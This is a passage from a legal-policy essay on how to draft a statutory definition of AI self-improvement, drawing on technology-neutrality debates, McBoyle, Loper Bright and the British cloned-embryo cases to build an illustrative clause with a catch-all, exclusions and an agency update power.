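Definitions based on results are the most difficult for companies to comply with. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) explains that a company may not know what to do when a rule requires a certain output rather than the installation of a certain component. Small companies find this hardest, so some regulations add examples of technology that complies.

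A self-improvement clause could also cover unforeseen techniques in the way American chemicals law covers new chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. A company needs permission to make any chemical that is not on the list, so the law covers new ones automatically. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 analysis, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, considers the same idea for AI models but warns that it might be difficult to apply. There is no test for whether a model is familiar that is as good as a chemist's check of whether two substances have the same formula.

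### The dispute over technology-neutral law

A technology-neutral law describes effects or functions. The US Copyright Act, for example, covers works fixed in an object "by any method now known or later developed". A technology-specific law names a type of device. Until 2001, for example, an American surveillance statute covered only equipment that recorded the numbers dialled on the telephone line it was attached to.

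Nicholas Garcia of Aspen Digital argues that a law prompted by AI often need not mention AI, because discrimination, deception and unsafe products all existed before it. He also cites early American telecommunications law, whose drafters were thinking of voice calls on dedicated circuits. Officials later struggled to classify networks that send data in packets. His advice is sound for discrimination but helps less with self-improvement, because the sponsors are concerned about AI building better AI, and a law can hardly control that without describing it.

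Koops (2006) argues in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* that a law should avoid naming particular technologies so that it lasts, but only as far as people can still tell what it requires. That limit depends partly on the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. He suggests dividing the rules between different levels of legislation, and combining abstract rules with concrete ones that are evaluated periodically.

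Technology-neutral wording can still become outdated. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* calls the approach "often self-defeating" and observes that American copyright law has needed countless revisions despite four decades of neutral default rules. The drafters of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 also meant it to accommodate new technology, yet parts of it are decades out of date, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). Cooper (2026) thinks the remedy is more neutrality, in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because people mean different things by "technology neutrality", as Reed (2007) points out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*.

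The law professor Paul Ohm (2010) argues in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* that when a technology-neutral law expands to cover new services, it loses its connection to the evidence that legislators considered. In 1994, for example, Congress worried that digital telephone exchanges were defeating police wiretaps, so it required "telecommunications carriers" to keep their systems easy to tap. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission applied that law to broadband and internet calls, which Congress had said little about in 1994. Libraries and universities objected, but a court upheld the decision.

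If Congress had named digital telephony, the Justice Department would have had to go back and ask for more authority. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset", because the law expires when people move to a new technology instead of on an arbitrary date, and the legislature then has to decide again.

Ohm can accept that a surveillance statute will expire, since the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution would still forbid unreasonable searches. He thinks the amendment's vagueness makes government lawyers cautious. AI self-improvement has no comparable background rule. If a statute named one training method, companies could switch to another and carry on unregulated, as British laboratories could when working with cloned embryos for a few weeks in 2001.

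His argument works much better for permissions. British law forbids implanting an embryo with altered DNA unless regulations name the process, so supporters of a new process have to go back to Parliament. A drafter can therefore use neutral words to impose a duty and specific words to make exceptions to it.

### A stolen aeroplane

How much a drafter needs these devices depends on how broadly judges will read a statute. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919 to aeroplanes. The Act covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which arguably includes an aeroplane. A lower court had sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine for transporting from Illinois to Oklahoma an aeroplane that he knew was stolen.

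The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. He thought the Act brought to mind "only the picture of vehicles moving on land", and that people deserve fair warning, in ordinary language, of what the law will punish. In his view, a court should not extend a statute just because "a similar policy applies", or because the legislature would probably have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft.

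Holmes and Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment on cloned embryos, reached different results, but both refused to guess what the legislature would have done about something it had not considered. Lord Bingham read the 1990 Act broadly because of its purpose, whereas Holmes thought a similar purpose was not enough to justify a broad reading. Holmes's case also involved a man's prison sentence, while nobody was on trial in the cloning case.

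Courts elsewhere have been bolder. According to Leenes, a Dutch professor of technology regulation, the Dutch Supreme Court decided that a provision protecting property covered electricity. The court reasoned that people can control, transfer and accumulate electricity, and that it has value, like the other assets the provision existed to protect.

The catch-all in the American theft law probably failed partly because every vehicle listed before it travelled on land. American judges still interpret general words by the specific ones around them. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, Chief Justice John Roberts used the "surrounding words" to determine what an "otherwise" clause covered.

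But they don't always do so. A supply-chain law covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product the government buys. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington used a dictionary to read "manipulate" as including ordinary skilled control. It upheld the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, although the company had openly stated its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

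A drafter therefore can't be sure whether American judges will read a catch-all too narrowly or too broadly. It helps to state that the catch-all applies even to processes unlike the listed ones, and to avoid attaching prison sentences to it. If executives can go to prison only for ignoring a written order about a particular project, the order gives them the fair warning that Holmes wanted.

### What *Loper Bright* leaves to agencies

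American drafters could once leave some vagueness for an agency to resolve. Under *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts now follow an agency's reading only if it persuades them.

The institute's 2024 analysis illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the "small electric motors" in an energy statute included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today a court would probably decide for itself which of the two definitions was better.

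*Loper Bright* does not stop an agency from defining a term when Congress expressly tells it to. Garcia therefore overstates the ruling when he writes, in his introduction to the handbook on AI definitions by Adams and colleagues, that policymakers can "no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies". The motor statute told the department to set standards and tests, but did not expressly tell it to define "small electric motor". President Biden's 2023 order on AI has better wording, because it told the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting.

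An express power can still be too narrow if it lets an agency change the number in a definition but not what is measured. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform each second. The Clinton administration repeatedly revised that threshold as ordinary computers got faster. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

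A very broad power could be challenged in court. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The institute imagines an agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years, then switches to a capability test because a new kind of AI needs little computing power. A court might find that Congress had not clearly authorised the switch. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is easy to meet now, but Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions itself.

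### A clause in four steps

Suppose Congress passes an Act whose stated purpose is to keep AI development from moving faster than people can control. The Act covers a short list of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies must notify an agency of any AI self-improvement and can be fined if they do not. Listing companies follows the approach of the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which points out that American regulators often supervise companies directly in fields such as insurance, where products change quickly. With a list, the drafter also does not have to define a frontier model.

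The core definition might read as follows.

> "AI self-improvement" means using an AI system to make a general-purpose AI model that is more capable than the developer's existing models, whether or not people direct, review or approve the work.

The definition covers AI-written code that staff approve, and AI-made training data or grading. Human review no longer takes a project outside the law. An agent that rewrites its own tools or notes isn't covered, because it doesn't make a new model. Three other cases are unclear. With continued learning, lawyers could dispute whether a model whose weights changed overnight is new. With chips and compilers, the AI makes the tool, but people then use it to make the model. With older tuning methods, a simple tuning program might not count as an AI system.

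The next step adds a catch-all.

> It also includes any other process, whether or not it resembles that one, by which an AI system increases the capability of any AI system, including itself, or the speed at which the developer can increase that capability.

The catch-all now covers tools and memory, continued learning, and chips and compilers, though it is still unclear whether it covers older tuning. It also covers a case the core definition misses, distillation that produces a model weaker than its teacher, as DeepSeek's did. But it is too broad, because a listed company would have to report a spam filter that learns from its users and an agent that adds a reminder to its notes.

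Legislators might not keep a catch-all this broad. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, once covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed that test and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Exclusions deal with the excess.

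> It does not include
>
> (a) the use of a program, other than a general-purpose AI model, that only chooses among settings or designs that people have specified;
>
> (b) improvements to a system that performs a single, well-defined task other than AI development; or
>
> (c) improvements that the developer can show have together cut the time or computing power it needs to reach a given level of capability by less than 5% over the past 12 months.

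Exclusion (a) takes older tuning methods out of the clause's scope. It has an exception for general-purpose models, so a company can't avoid the clause by having its best model choose among a million training recipes and calling the result tuning.

Exclusion (b) keeps the spam filter outside the clause. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) similarly excludes models limited to "a single, well-defined task". Exclusion (b) has to describe the system being improved. If it described the system doing the improving, it would exempt an AI that only designs chips, however much those chips sped up AI development. It includes the words "other than AI development" because a company might call automated AI research a single task.

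Exclusion (c) removes the reminder, and also the 1% saving that AlphaEvolve made in Gemini's training time, if the company made few other improvements that year. Five successive savings of 1% reduce the total by

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%,

which is still below the limit, but a sixth brings the reduction to about 5.9%. Without the word "together", a company could divide a large improvement into small ones and report none of them. The developer also has to prove that the gain is small. This matters for AI-written code, because it is hard to measure how much it speeds up research, and an agency that had to prove the gain would often be too late.

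| After adding | Approved code | Data or grading | Tools and memory | Continued learning | Chips or compilers | Older tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core definition | Caught | Caught | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Catch-all | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Unclear |
| Exclusions | Caught unless small | Caught unless small | Caught unless small | Caught unless small or single-task | Caught unless small | Missed |

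The last step is an update power.

> The agency may by regulation add a process to this definition or remove one, change the 5% figure, or replace the measure it applies to, if a new technique makes this necessary for the purpose of this Act. A regulation that adds a process expires after two years unless Congress enacts it.

This changes none of the six results on the day it takes effect, but it lets the agency correct them later. If companies released assistants that learned from millions of conversations a day, and the companies' estimates of the gain proved unreliable, the agency could explicitly cover that kind of learning or choose a better measure. The agency can narrow the definition as well as widen it, whereas section 1(6) of the 1990 Act only lets ministers add. The two-year limit, borrowed from Ohm's technology sunset, makes Congress decide again. If the agency does nothing, the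 original definition stays in force, as it would have under SB 1047.

A separate section of the Act would deal with doubtful cases. A company unsure whether the definition covered a project would have to ask the agency before starting it, then wait up to 30 days for an answer. The company's other work could continue in the meantime, and if no answer came, the project could begin. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a similarly narrow rule, under which auditors would ask the responsible staff to explain a piece of AI research, and work on that piece would stop if the staff couldn't explain it.

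Because the duty depends on the company's own doubt, a company doesn't break it by honestly misreading the law. The institute recommends the same approach for California's incident reports, which would include anything the developer thinks bears materially on public safety. The weakness is that a careless company may have few doubts, so the duty would rarely apply to it.

### How quickly the law has caught up

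OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, with at least two other versions in between, so the average gap was no more than 112 days. The table compares how long earlier legal repairs took with that gap. The times for the three British court and parliamentary repairs, and for the new definition of an embryo, are measured from the High Court's ruling of November 2001.

| Repair | Time taken | Number of 112-day gaps |
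|---|---|---|
| Emergency ban on implanting cloned embryos | About 3 weeks | 0.2 |
| Court of Appeal's ruling on cloned embryos | 64 days | 0.6 |
| Australian decision on iBlastoids | About 4 months | 1.1 |
| US adoption of Wassenaar's post-quantum controls | 5 months | 1.4 |
| House of Lords' ruling on cloned embryos | 16 months | 4.3 |
| New British definition of an embryo | Almost 8 years | 26 |

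Counting releases exaggerates the problem, because most new models don't require a new law. A better measure is how quickly a new technique starts to matter. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, and 25 days later it released R1, whose further training had doubled the score on a mathematics competition. Only the emergency ban came that quickly, and it left most of the gaps open.

The Australian decision is a better model for AI law because the committee already had authority over doubtful cases. An ordinary American regulation is slower. According to the institute's 2024 analysis, publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of major rules typically adds several months more. Congress can set a deadline or let the agency skip some steps. Agencies can also skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department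 did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Even so, if an agency could update the rules but not temporarily stop a new technique, the update would often come after the technique was in use.

### What these powers could do wrong

Broad wording can discourage harmless research, as Monash's long pause suggests. The illustrative clause should do less damage, because it covers only a few large companies, requires a notice instead of a licence, and lets work begin if the agency does not respond. Universities and startups could experiment freely, but if one of them discovered a much faster way for AI to improve AI, the law would not apply until the agency added it to the list. That gap seems acceptable in a duty to report, because it leaves small laboratories alone, but it would be harder to accept in a law that banned dangerous work.

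An update power also shifts political choices from Congress to officials. Ohm doubts that the executive branch understands technology much better than Congress, and thinks that in surveillance it sees only one side of the argument. An AI agency could extend its own authority or quietly exempt the companies it deals with every day. The clause limits this by letting the agency change the definition but not the duties or the fines. Still, how fast AI can develop before people lose control of it is a political judgement as well as a technical one, and the clause leaves much of that judgement to officials. The two-year limit returns the question to Congress, but if Congress is deadlocked, the addition lapses and the technique falls outside the definition again.

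A temporary stop is the easiest of these powers to abuse. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In a parallel case, a federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. An official who could halt a project for 30 days might also use that power to retaliate, and a month is a long time for a company to fall behind its competitors.

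The appeals judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 objected that export officials had almost unlimited discretion, that some applications had no deadline and that rejected applicants could not go to court. A stop on AI research should therefore end on a fixed date unless the agency gives written reasons for extending it and a court agrees. The agency could also use an extension if a company sent hundreds of trivial questions to hide the important one. These safeguards depend on judges being willing to examine the government's reasons. In the Anthropic case, the Washington court said that judges should resolve ambiguities in national security statutes in the government's favour.
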